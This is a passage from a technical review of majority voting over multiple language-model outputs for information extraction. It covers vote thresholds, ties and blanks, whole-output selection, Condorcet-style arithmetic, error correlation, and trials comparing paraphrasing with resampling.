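All three views follow the rule, but the combined record does not. Grandi proves that a majority vote over an odd number of views always preserves a rule on yes/no fields exactly when the rule can be written as a set of conditions with at most two fields each, such as "if there is a dose, there is a drug". The warning rule needs a condition with three fields, so the vote can break it.

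Voting on whole records avoids both problems. In the aspirin example, each record has one vote, so the system returns nothing. But disagreement over one field splits the votes for an otherwise correct record. If a record has ten fields and each is independently correct 95% of the time, all ten are correct in only 60% of the outputs.

A compromise is to vote on the most important field first. *ReviewMap* (2026), which classifies comments in peer reviews, has the models vote on the main category and then counts votes on its attributes only from the models that chose the winning category. In the aspirin example, aspirin wins two to one, so the program drops the clopidogrel view. The other two views give different doses and frequencies, so both fields stay unresolved. With more views, the winning dose and frequency could still come from different records. The program can prevent this by keeping,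 after each field, only the views that match every value chosen so far.

Yeh and colleagues compared similar options for combining answers and their cited sources. Choosing the answer first and taking the sources from the runs that gave it scored 0.892, while voting on answers and sources separately scored 0.889. The difference was not significant. However, the test had only 41 questions, and an answer and its citation are more loosely connected than a drug and its dose.

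It seems sensible to vote jointly on fields that make sense only together, such as drug, dose and frequency, and separately on the rest. The program should then check the result against the rules of the form. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026), a study of social factors such as housing and drug use, takes the most common of three responses and then removes events with a missing required field or an invalid value. It may be better to remove invalid values before the vote as well, so that they can't outvote a valid one.

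### Setting the threshold

When the output is a list, the number of votes a record needs determines how many true records the system misses and how many false ones it returns. Suppose five views of a document produce six different records. Four are true, with 5, 4, 3 and 2 votes, and two are false, with 2 and 1.

| Votes required | True records kept | False records kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
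|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 (strict majority) | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 5 (unanimous) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A strict majority returns no false records, but F1 is higher with a threshold of two. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove a general result that explains why. If $p$ is the true probability that a record is correct and $F^*$ is the best F1 that any threshold can reach, the best rule is to keep the record when

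$$p \ge \frac{F^*}{2}$$

The cut-off is half the best achievable F1, and F1 can't exceed 1, so the cut-off is never above 0.5. In the example, the best F1 is 0.89 and the cut-off is 0.44. One of the two records with two votes is true, so each has a probability of 0.5 of being true. This is above the cut-off, so keeping both raises F1.

The same result is a reason to be careful with F1. On a hard task where the best F1 is 0.4, the rule keeps any record with at least a 20% chance of being correct. Few hospitals would want records that uncertain in a medication list. If a false record does harm $c_f$ and a missed one does harm $c_m$, the usual rule for minimizing expected harm is to keep a record when its probability of being correct, $p$, is above $c_f/(c_f + c_m)$. If a false dose is four times as bad as a missing one, this threshold is 80%.

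Neither rule can treat a record's share of the votes as its probability of being correct, because a record with 40% of the votes may be right much more or less often than 40% of the time. The operator has to use labelled documents to measure how often records with each number of votes are correct.

### Thresholds on real data

Cao and colleagues measured the effect of the threshold on named entity recognition in biomedical text. Their eight votes came from eight different models. They counted names as equal if they differed only in capitals, spacing or punctuation, and they kept repeated mentions separate:

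| Votes required, out of eight | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% | 88.0% | 69.4% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 80.5% | 42.8% | 55.9% |
| 6 | 87.8% | 26.3% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 94.0% | 11.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 78.8% | 81.2% | 80.0% |

The best of these thresholds was two votes, well below a majority, but it still did worse than GPT-5.5 alone. Six of the models found fewer than half of the names, so a high threshold discarded most of what the stronger models had found. One model's answers to different paraphrases should be more equal in quality, but a set of poor paraphrases could have the same effect.

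With labelled data, a system can use more than the vote count. Cao and colleagues trained a scorer that also used which names the two strongest models had found, the type and length of each name, and whether it occurred in the text. On the test documents, the scorer recovered 52% of the names with a precision of 93.9%, while requiring a unanimous vote recovered 12% with a precision of 95.2%.

In the plant-breeding system of Zhao and Wang, the best threshold was slightly above a majority. The total score is a weighted average for entities and relations, based on F1, precision and recall, and relations count for 60%. On 100 labelled documents, the steps added the following:

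| Configuration | Entities | Relations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, one output | 0.710 | 0.238 | 0.427 |
| Relaxed prompt, one output | 0.686 | 0.186 | 0.386 |
| Balanced prompt, one output | 0.698 | 0.193 | 0.395 |
| All three prompts, one output each | 0.718 | 0.251 | 0.438 |
| The same, with similar documents as examples | 0.735 | 0.310 | 0.480 |
| The same, with 60 outputs per prompt and a vote | 0.746 | 0.370 | 0.521 |

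The last row requires 91 votes out of 180. The score peaked at 0.529 with a threshold of 100, but on so few documents the difference is too small to prefer 100 over a plain majority. The model probably repeats its own mistakes, so a relation that appears in half the outputs is correct less than half the time. This would explain why the score peaked above half the votes, which may seem inconsistent with the result of Lipton and colleagues.

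The three prompts together scored only 0.011 higher than the strict prompt. Adding examples raised the score by 0.042, and the extra outputs raised it by 0.041, mostly on relations. Because the temperature was zero, the variety in the repeated outputs came mainly from the examples, which the system drew at random for each call. With 45 outputs instead of 180, the score was already 0.520. On the competition's test documents, the full system came first with 0.499, and the runner-up scored 0.497.

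One threshold may not suit every field. Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq worked on completing a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as subject, relation and object. The model answered from memory, 20 times per question, and they chose a separate threshold for each relation on validation data:

| Relation | Share of answers required | F1 with one answer | F1 with 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that border a country | 50% | 62.8% | 90.5% |
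| Stock exchanges that list a company | 30% | 18.9% | 56.4% |
| Winners of an award | 5% | 1.1% | 4.6% |

For awards, the system kept any name that appeared in at least 5% of the 20 answers, which meant every name the model mentioned. An award can have more than 200 winners, and each answer covered only a few of them. On the test data, this approach found 19% of the winners, compared with 9% for the competition's simple baseline, but its precision was 5%, compared with the baseline's 24%. Each set had only ten awards, so the figures are rough.

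### Pooling answers and checking them afterwards

The lowest possible threshold keeps every item that any view found. Chen and Fleming used this threshold with one to four questions about each patent. Each question asked for the complete list of components, but from a different angle, such as the function of the components or the signals between them.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
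| One question | 65.6% | 57.3% | 56.3% |
| Two questions, pooled | 87.8% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| Three questions, pooled | 90.7% | 22.5% | 34.8% |
| Four questions, pooled | 92.1% | 16.9% | 27.8% |
| Four questions, pooled, then four checks per candidate | 81.4% | 73.8% | 73.5% |

The answers to the second question included most of what was missing from the answers to the first, and later questions mainly added errors and duplicates to the pool. Chen and Fleming attribute the loss of precision mostly to the same component appearing under several names.

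For the final row, the model answered up to four further questions about each candidate, such as whether it was a real sensor and whether it was the same as another candidate. The system kept candidates with at least half of the votes. This lost some correct components, but the result was much better than with one question. This design uses voting to check records instead of to find them, which suits documents where each view yields a different part of the answer. The number of additional calls grows with the number of candidates. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and a current one would probably miss less on the first attempt.

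### Ties and blanks

Ties are common with few views. *Screening Routine Clinical Notes for Epilepsy Surgery Candidates Using Large Language Models* had six models vote and broke ties in favour of the model with the highest F1. With paraphrases, the equivalent is to favour the wording that did best on labelled documents. *ReviewMap* breaks ties on the main category by a fixed order of models, which is arbitrary but gives the same result every time. If the field is a dose, returning nothing is safer than using either tie-break.

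*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) describes voting rules ranging from plurality to unanimity. It distinguishes accuracy, the chance of getting a correct answer, from trust, the chance that a returned answer is correct. Requiring more votes to agree tends to raise trust but leaves more questions unanswered.

Blanks need a rule of their own. Suppose five views return "Monday", "Monday" and three blanks for the start date:

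| Treatment of blanks | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A blank is an answer | Empty field, by three votes to two | Missing a date that the note does contain |
| Blanks do not count | "Monday", by two votes to none | Returning a date that two views invented |
| Blanks count only towards the total, and a value needs a majority | No decision, since "Monday" has two votes of five | More work for reviewers |

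Yeh and colleagues compared the first two rules for answering questions from documents. With nine runs, the score was 0.882 when blanks could win and 0.894 when the system ignored them, giving no answer only if every run was blank. Ignoring blanks was a natural choice because needless blanks were the most common error, at 26.8% of errors. The scoring also favored it, since a correct value was worth 75% of the score and avoiding false answers only 10%.

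*PrecLLM*, a system for finding conditions in patient records, also ignores blanks. It classifies each of a patient's notes as "yes", "no" or "unknown" and compares only the numbers of "yes" and "no". If these are tied, or every note is "unknown", the result is "undecided". Ignoring blanks is reasonable when the notes are different, since a note about a broken wrist gives no evidence about epilepsy. But paraphrases of one note should all contain the same facts, so if most of them yield no start date, that is some evidence that the note has none.

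How a blank is counted should therefore depend on its cause. If the model reports that the document does not give a date, that should count as an answer. A failed call or unreadable output should not count, and it is best to rerun the call. A rewrite that has lost the date should be excluded. The output format needs separate values for "not stated" and for a failure so that the program can tell them apart.

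*UVLM* (2026), a tool for testing models that read images, removes failed runs from the vote but still counts them when it calculates agreement. If three of five runs fail and the other two give matching answers, agreement is 40%, not 100%, and the tool reports no consensus.

In a vote on lists, an output that omits a record in effect votes against it, so a failed output counts against every record. If two of five outputs fail and the threshold stays at three votes, a record must appear in all three remaining outputs, and the system will miss more correct records. Lowering the threshold to two requires only a majority of the remaining outputs, but two outputs that share a mistake are then enough to add a false record.

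### Choosing one whole output

Another way to keep linked fields together is to choose one complete output. ThinkTwice, the system that Zubillaga and colleagues built, generates 64 outputs for each document and selects the one that is most similar to the others:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t_j} \sum_{k=1}^{N} F_1(t_j, t_k)$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_N$ are the outputs, and $F_1(t_j, t_k)$ measures how much two of them overlap. In the example of countries that border the United States, "Canada, Mexico" has a total similarity of 1.83 to the other three answers, and the next best, "Canada", has 1.33. The method therefore selects "Canada, Mexico", even though no two lists are the same.

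With labelled documents, ThinkTwice can also train a reward model, a separate model that scores each output. Zubillaga and colleagues tested both methods on MUC-4, a collection of news articles about attacks, kidnappings and similar events, and on BETTER, which has longer documents and more complex records. The scores are forms of F1:

| Selection | MUC-4, fine-tuned Llama | MUC-4, fine-tuned Qwen3 | BETTER, Llama without training | BETTER, Qwen3 without training |
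|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output, most probable words | 28.5 | 36.0 | 14.8 | 16.1 |
| Most frequent whole output | 28.4 | 35.7 | 10.5 | 16.3 |
| Most similar to the others | 36.6 | 40.8 | 15.3 | 19.5 |
| Reward model | 41.1 | 42.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Best of the 64 outputs | 56.6 | 58.3 | 34.1 | 36.7 |

Counting identical outputs barely helped and clearly hurt in one case, while comparing outputs by similarity improved every score. The last row shows the scores a perfect selector would achieve. Even the reward model scored below these, so a better output was often available than the one it selected.

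Choosing a whole output can't create a record that appears in none of the outputs, but it also can't combine correct records from different outputs, as voting on records does. Zubillaga and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches, and their outputs came from resampling, so it is unclear which would work better with paraphrases.

### Ranked answers

If a field has one value and several plausible candidates, the model can rank them. *Robust Knowledge Extraction from Large Language Models using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proposes this for diagnosing diseases and technical faults. The method repeats the query and merges the rankings with a version of the Borda count that allows incomplete rankings. In the ordinary Borda count with three candidates, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place none. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*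 (2025) applies the Borda count to multiple-choice and open-ended question answering.

The Borda count can pick a winner other than the majority's first choice. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a paper on learning from human preferences, two of five people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red beats blue by seven points to six because nobody ranks red last.

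Asking the model for a ranked list of answers and giving each one points may be useful for a field such as the main reason for admission, where Murin found that different prompts often led to different but defensible categories. It makes little sense for a dose, because the note contains only one current dose. A model that has to name a second and third choice will fill the list with old or invented doses, which then receive points.

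## When a vote raises accuracy: the arithmetic

A vote can be more or less accurate than a single view, depending on how accurate the views are, whether their wrong answers coincide, and whether they fail on the same fields. The effect of each can be worked out with small numbers.

### Independent votes with two possible answers

The simplest case is a field with only two possible values, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. Suppose that $N$ views, an odd number, each have the same chance $p$ of returning the right value. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that knowing one view is wrong doesn't change the odds for the others. The majority is right when more than half of the views are:

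$$P_N = \sum_{k > N/2} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

If each of five views is right 70% of the time, exactly three are right 30.9% of the time, exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%. The majority vote is therefore right 83.7% of the time. If each view is right 40% of the time, the vote is right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than a single view.

| Chance per view | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
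|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Condorcet's jury theorem dates from 1785. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%. If each is right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as voters are added.

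Going from three votes to five shows why voting raises accuracy only when each view is right more than half the time. The two new votes can change the result only if the first three split two to one. If each view is right with probability $p$ = 70%, the new votes turn a wrong result into a right one 9.3% of the time and a right result into a wrong one 4.0% of the time, which accounts for the rise from 78.4% to 83.7%. The ratio of corrections to new errors is $p/(1-p)$ however many votes there are already, so adding two votes raises accuracy exactly when $p$ is above one half.

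*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a standard upper bound, $e^{-2N(p-1/2)^2}$, on the error of a vote over $N$ views when $p$ is above one half. The error therefore shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a handful of views. For five views at 70% accuracy, the bound is 67%, while the actual error is 16.3%.

A wider winning margin also makes the majority more likely to be right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time, but only 84.5% when they split eight to six. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and the winning side leads by $d$ votes, the odds that it is right are $(p/(1-p))^d$. With five views at 70%, a three-to-two result is right 70% of the time, no more often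 than a single view. A four-to-one result is right 92.7% of the time, and a five-to-nothing result 98.6%. This is a reason to abstain when the margin is narrow, although these percentages hold only if the errors are independent.

### When wrong answers scatter

A dose has many possible wrong values, so the wrong votes can be split among them. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the jury theorem to plurality voting over any number of options. As the number of independent votes grows, the right answer's chance of winning approaches 100% if each vote is more likely to go to it than to any single wrong answer, even when that likelihood is below one half.

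Suppose each view returns the right dose 40% of the time. The result then depends on how the other 60% is divided (ties are broken at random):

| Wrong answers | Right after 5 votes | Limit with ever more votes |
|---|---|---|
| One, at 60% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Two, at 30% each | 44.7% | 100% |
| Six, at 10% each | 59.6% | 100% |

Much of the difference comes from cases where two of the five views are right. If the other three views return three different doses, the right dose wins with two votes. If two of them agree, the vote is tied, and if all three agree, the right dose loses. If the system abstains on ties, the figure in the last row falls from 59.6% to 50.9%.

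A log of which views were right is generally not enough to work out how accurate a vote would have been, because that also depends on which responses agree. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) make this point about resampling. A team that tests its views one at a time should therefore store the extracted values as well as the scores.

It can take many voters for accuracy to get close to its limit. In an example from List and Goodin, each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and 30%, 20% and 10% chances of choosing the three wrong ones. The correct option wins outright 51.2% of the time with 11 voters and 77.0% with 51, but few operators would pay for 51 views of a document.

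Wrong answers in extraction also don't always scatter. Views that misread the warfarin note will tend to return the same wrong answer, the old dose, whereas a garbled number might come out differently each time. If 50% of views return the old dose and 40% the current one, adding votes makes the result worse. In the Gadamer example, a single wrong answer got more votes than the right one.

### Fields that differ in difficulty

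The calculations so far give every field the same chance of being right, but in practice some fields are easy and others are hard. Suppose that a view is right 90% of the time on 80% of the fields and 20% of the time on the rest, that each field again has two possible values, and that the votes on any one field are independent. A single view is then right on 76.0% of all fields.

| Votes | Easy fields | Hard fields | All fields |
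|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 20.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 79.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 2.0% | 80.3% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Five votes raise accuracy by 4.5 points. Condorcet's formula, applied to the average accuracy of 76%, gives 90.7%, a gain of almost 15 points.

Voting also lowers accuracy on the hard fields, which the overall figure doesn't show. In a sample of 200 fields, the expected number of right answers rises from 144 to about 159 on the 160 easy fields but falls from 8 to about 2 on the 40 hard ones. If the hard fields are the changed doses, the vote makes the database more accurate overall but less accurate where mistakes are most dangerous. Overall accuracy peaks at five votes and then slips, because the easy fields have almost nothing left to gain while accuracy on the hard fields keeps falling.

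### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

In that example, the views' errors are correlated even though the views never influence one another. If one view is right about a field, the field is probably easy, so a second view is right 86.3% of the time instead of 76.0%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to treat votes as independent merely because the voters don't affect each other, since shared evidence and other common causes can also make votes correlate. Votes over paraphrases of a hospital note have several common causes: the facts in the note, the field definitions and the model.

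The usual measure is the average correlation $r$ between pairs of views, where each view scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It is 0 for independent views and 1 for views that are always right or wrong together. For repeated samples from one model, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, express it through the difficulty of the items:

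$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of a right answer on item $i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p_i$ across items. In the example, the variance of $p_i$ is 0.0784 and the denominator is 0.1824, so $r$ is 0.43. All of the correlation comes from the mix of easy and hard fields.

Correlated votes carry less information than independent ones. The share of views that are right has the variance

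$$\frac{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}{N}\,\bigl(1 + (N-1)\,r\bigr)$$

and the effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would have the same variance:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

Five votes with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.3 independent votes. Twenty are equivalent to 3.0, and the limit for any number of votes is $1/r$, or 3.3. Real correlations can be higher than 0.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 study of language models as evaluators, found that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones.

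The formula comes from survey sampling. It matches the variance of the vote share, but that variance doesn't by itself determine how often the majority is right. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of stock-trading signals, notes that even with three voters, the majority's accuracy also depends on how often all three are right together, which correlations between pairs don't determine.

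The gap can be large. The three cases below all have an average accuracy of about 76%, a correlation of about 0.43 and an effective number of votes of 1.8. The middle row uses the smooth Beta distribution of difficulty that Zhang assumes.

| How difficulty varies | One view | 5 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of fields at 0.9, 20% at 0.2 | 76.0% | 80.5% | 80% |
| Smooth spread from easy to hard | 76.0% | 78.9% | about 80% |
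| 58% of fields at 1.0, 42% at 0.43 | 76.1% | 73.6% | 58% |

In the last case, voting lowers accuracy because many fields have slightly less than a one-half chance of being extracted correctly, and voting reduces that chance further. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a normal approximation to convert the effective number into an accuracy. This gives about 80% for every row, including the one where voting lowers accuracy by 2.5 points.

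The formula can also be too pessimistic. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes it as the simplest baseline, suited to cases where only right and wrong matter and a wrong result requires the failing voters to give the same wrong answer. When they give different wrong doses, a plurality vote can do better than the effective number suggests. The formula is best used as a warning that twenty views may be worth little more than five.

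### What more views can and cannot do

As the number of votes on a field grows, the result settles on whatever answer the model gives most often for that field. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that $N$ independent votes return the most common answer with a probability of at least

$$1 - (M-1)\,e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$$

where $M$ is the number of possible answers and $\gamma$ is the lead of the most common answer over the next. Nothing in the proof requires that answer to be right. It also covers votes over randomly altered copies of a model, because it needs only independent draws from one distribution of answers, and views from randomly chosen rewrites fit that description too.

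Overall accuracy therefore tends to the share of items on which the right answer is the most common one. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove this for plurality voting, and they also show how far correlation limits the eventual change when there are two possible answers:

$$|\pi - \bar{p}| \le 2\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})\,(1-r)$$

Here $\pi$ is the accuracy that voting approaches as the number of votes grows. With an average accuracy of 76% and a correlation of 0.43, $\pi$ can be at most 21 points above or below that average. At a correlation of 0.8, the difference is at most 7 points. The bound doesn't determine whether voting raises or lowers accuracy.

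Tests of this limit used 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and covered school and competition mathematics, science questions and general knowledge. None of these is an extraction task. Each model answered every question up to 30 times, and most of them gave the answer before any reasoning. Going from 2 votes to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, a single answer was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right on 54.4% of the questions. The right answer was often among the 30, but it was seldom the most common one when a single answer usually failed. Estimates of each model's answer distribution predicted the accuracy of the vote to within half a point on average.

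The two models that reasoned before answering gained 7.2 and 2.8 points when the number of votes increased from one to 30. Fortuna and Bertalanič link these gains to the models' lower correlation, and the gains are also consistent with the success of resampling on written-out reasoning. An extraction prompt that asks only for a JSON record is closer to the answer-first condition, so resampling it may well add little.

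### What a rewrite has to change

Resampling draws more answers from the same distribution, so it can't fix a field on which the model usually gives the wrong answer. Rewrites can, because each wording has its own distribution and the vote draws on all of them. To improve on resampling, rewrites have to change which fields the model gets wrong, or make the right answer the most common one on some fields where it wasn't before, without lowering the model's overall accuracy on each wording.

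Suppose the only candidate doses in the warfarin note are 3 mg and 5 mg. If the original wording yields the correct 3 mg 20% of the time, a majority vote over five samples from it is right 5.8% of the time. If four rewrites that put the new dose first each yield 3 mg 70% of the time, a majority vote over one sample from the original and one from each rewrite is right 70.5% of the time.

Lowering the correlation does not always make the vote more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of one model from 0.2 to 1.0, the correlation fell and more questions had at least one correct sample, but the vote was no more accurate because the extra variety went into wrong answers. *Cognitive Cells* lists changes to the prompt among the ways to lower the correlation, and these could fail in the same way.

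The next table extends the mixed-difficulty example, with easy fields again 80% of the total. It compares five samples of the original wording with five views from each of three invented sets of rewrites. Each chance of a correct answer is an average over the rewrites in a set, so it moves towards the middle for a field on which some rewrites succeed and others fail.

| Views | Easy | Hard | Average per view | $r$ | Effective votes | After 5 votes |
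|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, resampled | 0.90 | 0.20 | 76.0% | 0.43 | 1.8 | 80.5% |
| Rewrites that spread the errors | 0.88 | 0.28 | 76.0% | 0.32 | 2.2 | 81.6% |
| Rewrites that lose information | 0.82 | 0.25 | 70.6% | 0.25 | 2.5 | 78.6% |
| Rewrites that rescue hard fields | 0.82 | 0.52 | 76.0% | 0.08 | 3.8 | 87.3% |

Errors on the rewrites that lose information are much less correlated than errors on the resampled original, so the effective number of votes is higher, but the voted result is still 1.9 points worse. Each rewrite is 5.4 points less accurate than the original, and the added independence recovers only part of that loss. A team that chose its rewrites by correlation alone would prefer this set to the one that spreads the errors.

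The last set does best because the probability of a right answer on the hard fields is now 0.52, just above one half. More votes now help on every field, and accuracy approaches 100% as the number of votes grows. If that probability were 0.48, five votes would do almost as well, but more votes would again slowly reduce accuracy on the hard fields.

### When the original is better than its rewrites

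In the *Text2NGAC* study of access rules, the model was less accurate on paraphrases than on the original sentences. An equal vote can then be less accurate than the original alone, even if the errors are independent. Suppose there are two possible values and four paraphrases, each giving the right answer 70% of the time. If the answer from the original is right 85% of the time, the five-way vote is right 87.7% of the time. If the original is right 90% of the time, the vote is right only 89.0% of the time. The vote helps only when the original's accuracy is below about 88.6%.

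Weighting the votes avoids this. If the system keeps the answer from the original wording unless all four rewrites return the other answer, accuracy in the 90% case rises to 91.7%. The right weights depend on how accurate each wording is, which the operator can learn only from labelled documents.

Votes among different models involve the same trade-off. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. With correlated errors, a panel of weaker but more varied models can be more accurate. In their example, four models averaging 72% accuracy got a medical question right and a panel averaging 81% got it wrong, though a single question shows only that this can happen.

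Larger tests have mostly favoured quality. Fortuna and Bertalanič chose the best combination of five models on half of their questions and tested it on the other half. The vote was right 83.2% of the time, 22 points above the average member but 3.6 points below the strongest member alone. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) also found no established benefit on geometry problems from pooling several models' responses instead of sampling a single model. A vote over paraphrases therefore has to beat the best single wording, and comparing it with the average wording would overstate its benefit.

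## What trials have found about accuracy, stability and cost

Most trials of voting over different wordings have used question answering or classification. They usually compare the vote with a single call. Only a few also compare it with resampling, which uses about as much compute and cannot distort the input. Accuracy has typically risen by a few points at most, and it fell slightly in the task closest to extraction.

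### Paraphrasing against resampling

Kozodoi and colleagues published the broadest comparison in August 2026. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, on 400 items from each of six benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, MMMLU has the same kind of questions in 14 languages, and MMMU has questions that include images. HLE has very hard questions from experts, Math500 has mathematics problems, and IMDB asks whether a film review is positive or negative. In every condition, the model reasoned in up to 200 words before answering.

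The trial compared three ways of getting several answers to vote on: rewording the question, adding typing errors to it, and resampling. Disagreement in the table is the share of questions on which the votes were not unanimous. These figures use four variants of each question and exclude IMDB.

| Method | Gain over a single call | 95% interval | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 1.8 points | 0.9 to 2.7 | 27.4% |
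| Typing errors | 1.3 points | 0.3 to 2.2 | 37.8% |
| Resampling | 0.9 points | 0.0 to 1.8 | 22.8% |

Paraphrasing beat resampling on five of the six benchmarks. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about 21 questions out of 2,400.

Typing errors produced the most disagreement but a smaller gain than paraphrasing. On Math500, they split the votes on 38.0% of questions, against 8.3% for paraphrases, presumably because a wrong character in a formula can change the problem. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that disagreement helps a vote only if the variants keep the meaning. On MMMU, slightly rotating the image or adjusting its brightness and contrast gained 1.5 points, but combining this with rewording the question scored a point below a single call.

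The headline figures from Kozodoi and colleagues don't quite compare equal numbers of calls, although they describe the comparison that way. They used a separate sample of questions to choose two, four or six votes for each method and benchmark, and the number always differed between paraphrasing and resampling. On Math500, paraphrasing led by 1.52 points with four votes against resampling's six, which is good evidence in its favour. On MMMLU, it led by 1.50 points with six votes against two. That lead is harder to interpret, because a vote between two samples of the same prompt, with ties broken at random, is on average exactly as accurate as one sample. An appendix counts one more candidate answer than the stated number, so the MMMLU comparison may have been seven votes against three.

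Paraphrasing's advantage over resampling also depends on the number of votes. In a longer run on Math500, paraphrasing peaked at five votes, while resampling kept improving and had nearly caught up by ten.

Stronger models gained less. On MMMLU, the accuracies were:

| Method | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.75% | 85.50% | 88.25% |
| Resampling | 81.00% | 86.75% | 88.25% |
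| Typing errors | 81.25% | 86.75% | 87.00% |
| Paraphrasing | 82.50% | 87.50% | 88.50% |

On 400 questions, paraphrasing raised the number of correct answers by 11 for Haiku, eight for Sonnet and one for Opus. A single call to Sonnet was more accurate than Haiku with voting, and a single call to Opus was more accurate than Sonnet with voting. Voting with Haiku took at least seven calls per question, six for answers and one for the paraphrases. A single Sonnet call is therefore both cheaper and more accurate if it costs less than seven Haiku calls.

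Having Sonnet or Opus write the paraphrases did not improve Haiku's accuracy, which averaged 71.5% across the six benchmarks with its own paraphrases, 71.5% with Sonnet's and 71.1% with Opus's. Differences this small are probably noise, since the same Haiku set-up scores 82.50% on MMMLU in one table of the paper and 81.70% in another.

The trial tested only three models, all from one family and all older than today's. If the gain keeps shrinking as models improve, voting may add almost nothing for the best current models on questions like these. None of the six tasks is extraction. Each item has one short answer, often from a list of options, so the trial didn't test matching records across views or keeping linked fields together.

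### Sorting text into categories

Classification resembles extracting a field with a closed list of values. In *PAG-LLM* (Yadav, Tang and Srinivasan, 2024), a language model classified customer requests by intent, meaning what the customer wants. It labelled the original request and several paraphrases, then combined the labels according to its confidence in each. Errors fell by 22.7% on the CLINC dataset and by 15.1% on the Banking dataset. CLINC has 150 intents from ten domains, and Banking has 77 from one (*Beyond the Known*, 2024).

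These are relative reductions. If the model had misclassified 10% of requests at first, a 22.7% reduction would lower the error rate by 2.3 points, to 7.7%. The method helped most on requests where the model was uncertain. It also reduced the number of labels the model gave that were not on the list.

Weighting votes by confidence can change which answer wins. Suppose the model answers "card lost" for two versions of the input, with a confidence of 0.4 each, and "card stolen" for a third, with 0.9. A plain vote picks "card lost" by two to one, but "card stolen" wins when the confidences are added up, by 0.9 to 0.8. The results of *PAG-LLM* therefore reflect both paraphrasing and weighting, and a plain vote might have produced smaller gains.

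An earlier trial did use a plain vote. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DAIL*, had ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 paraphrase the text they were about to classify. The prompt contained at most one worked example per category, to imitate a project with little labelled data. With ChatGPT, the accuracies on four of the eight datasets were:

| Dataset | Original only | One rewrite only | Vote over original and four rewrites |
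|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (positive or negative sentiment) | 93.6% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| TREC (type of question) | 77.1% | 79.6% | 84.6% |
| AG News (news topic) | 84.6% | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Yahoo (question topic) | 64.3% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Mean of all eight datasets | 69.7% | 70.6% | 72.7% |

The vote raised the mean by 3.1 points for ChatGPT and 2.6 for PaLM 2. On Yahoo, replacing the original with a single rewrite added 5.3 of the 6.0 points, so most of the gain came from rewriting rather than voting. On TREC, the vote added more than the rewrite did. The rewrites in this trial were, on average, slightly easier for the model than the originals, unlike the paraphrases in *Text2NGAC*.

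Li and colleagues also compared their method with resampling on three datasets. On TREC, paraphrasing scored 84.6% and resampling 78.2%. On SST5, a five-level sentiment test, the scores were 55.4% and 54.8%. On Emotion, both scored 55.6%, but the main results list paraphrasing at 54.6%, so it may have done worse than resampling. The prompts didn't include worked examples of reasoning, as the original tests of resampling did, and this may have lowered resampling's scores.

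### Text unlike the training data

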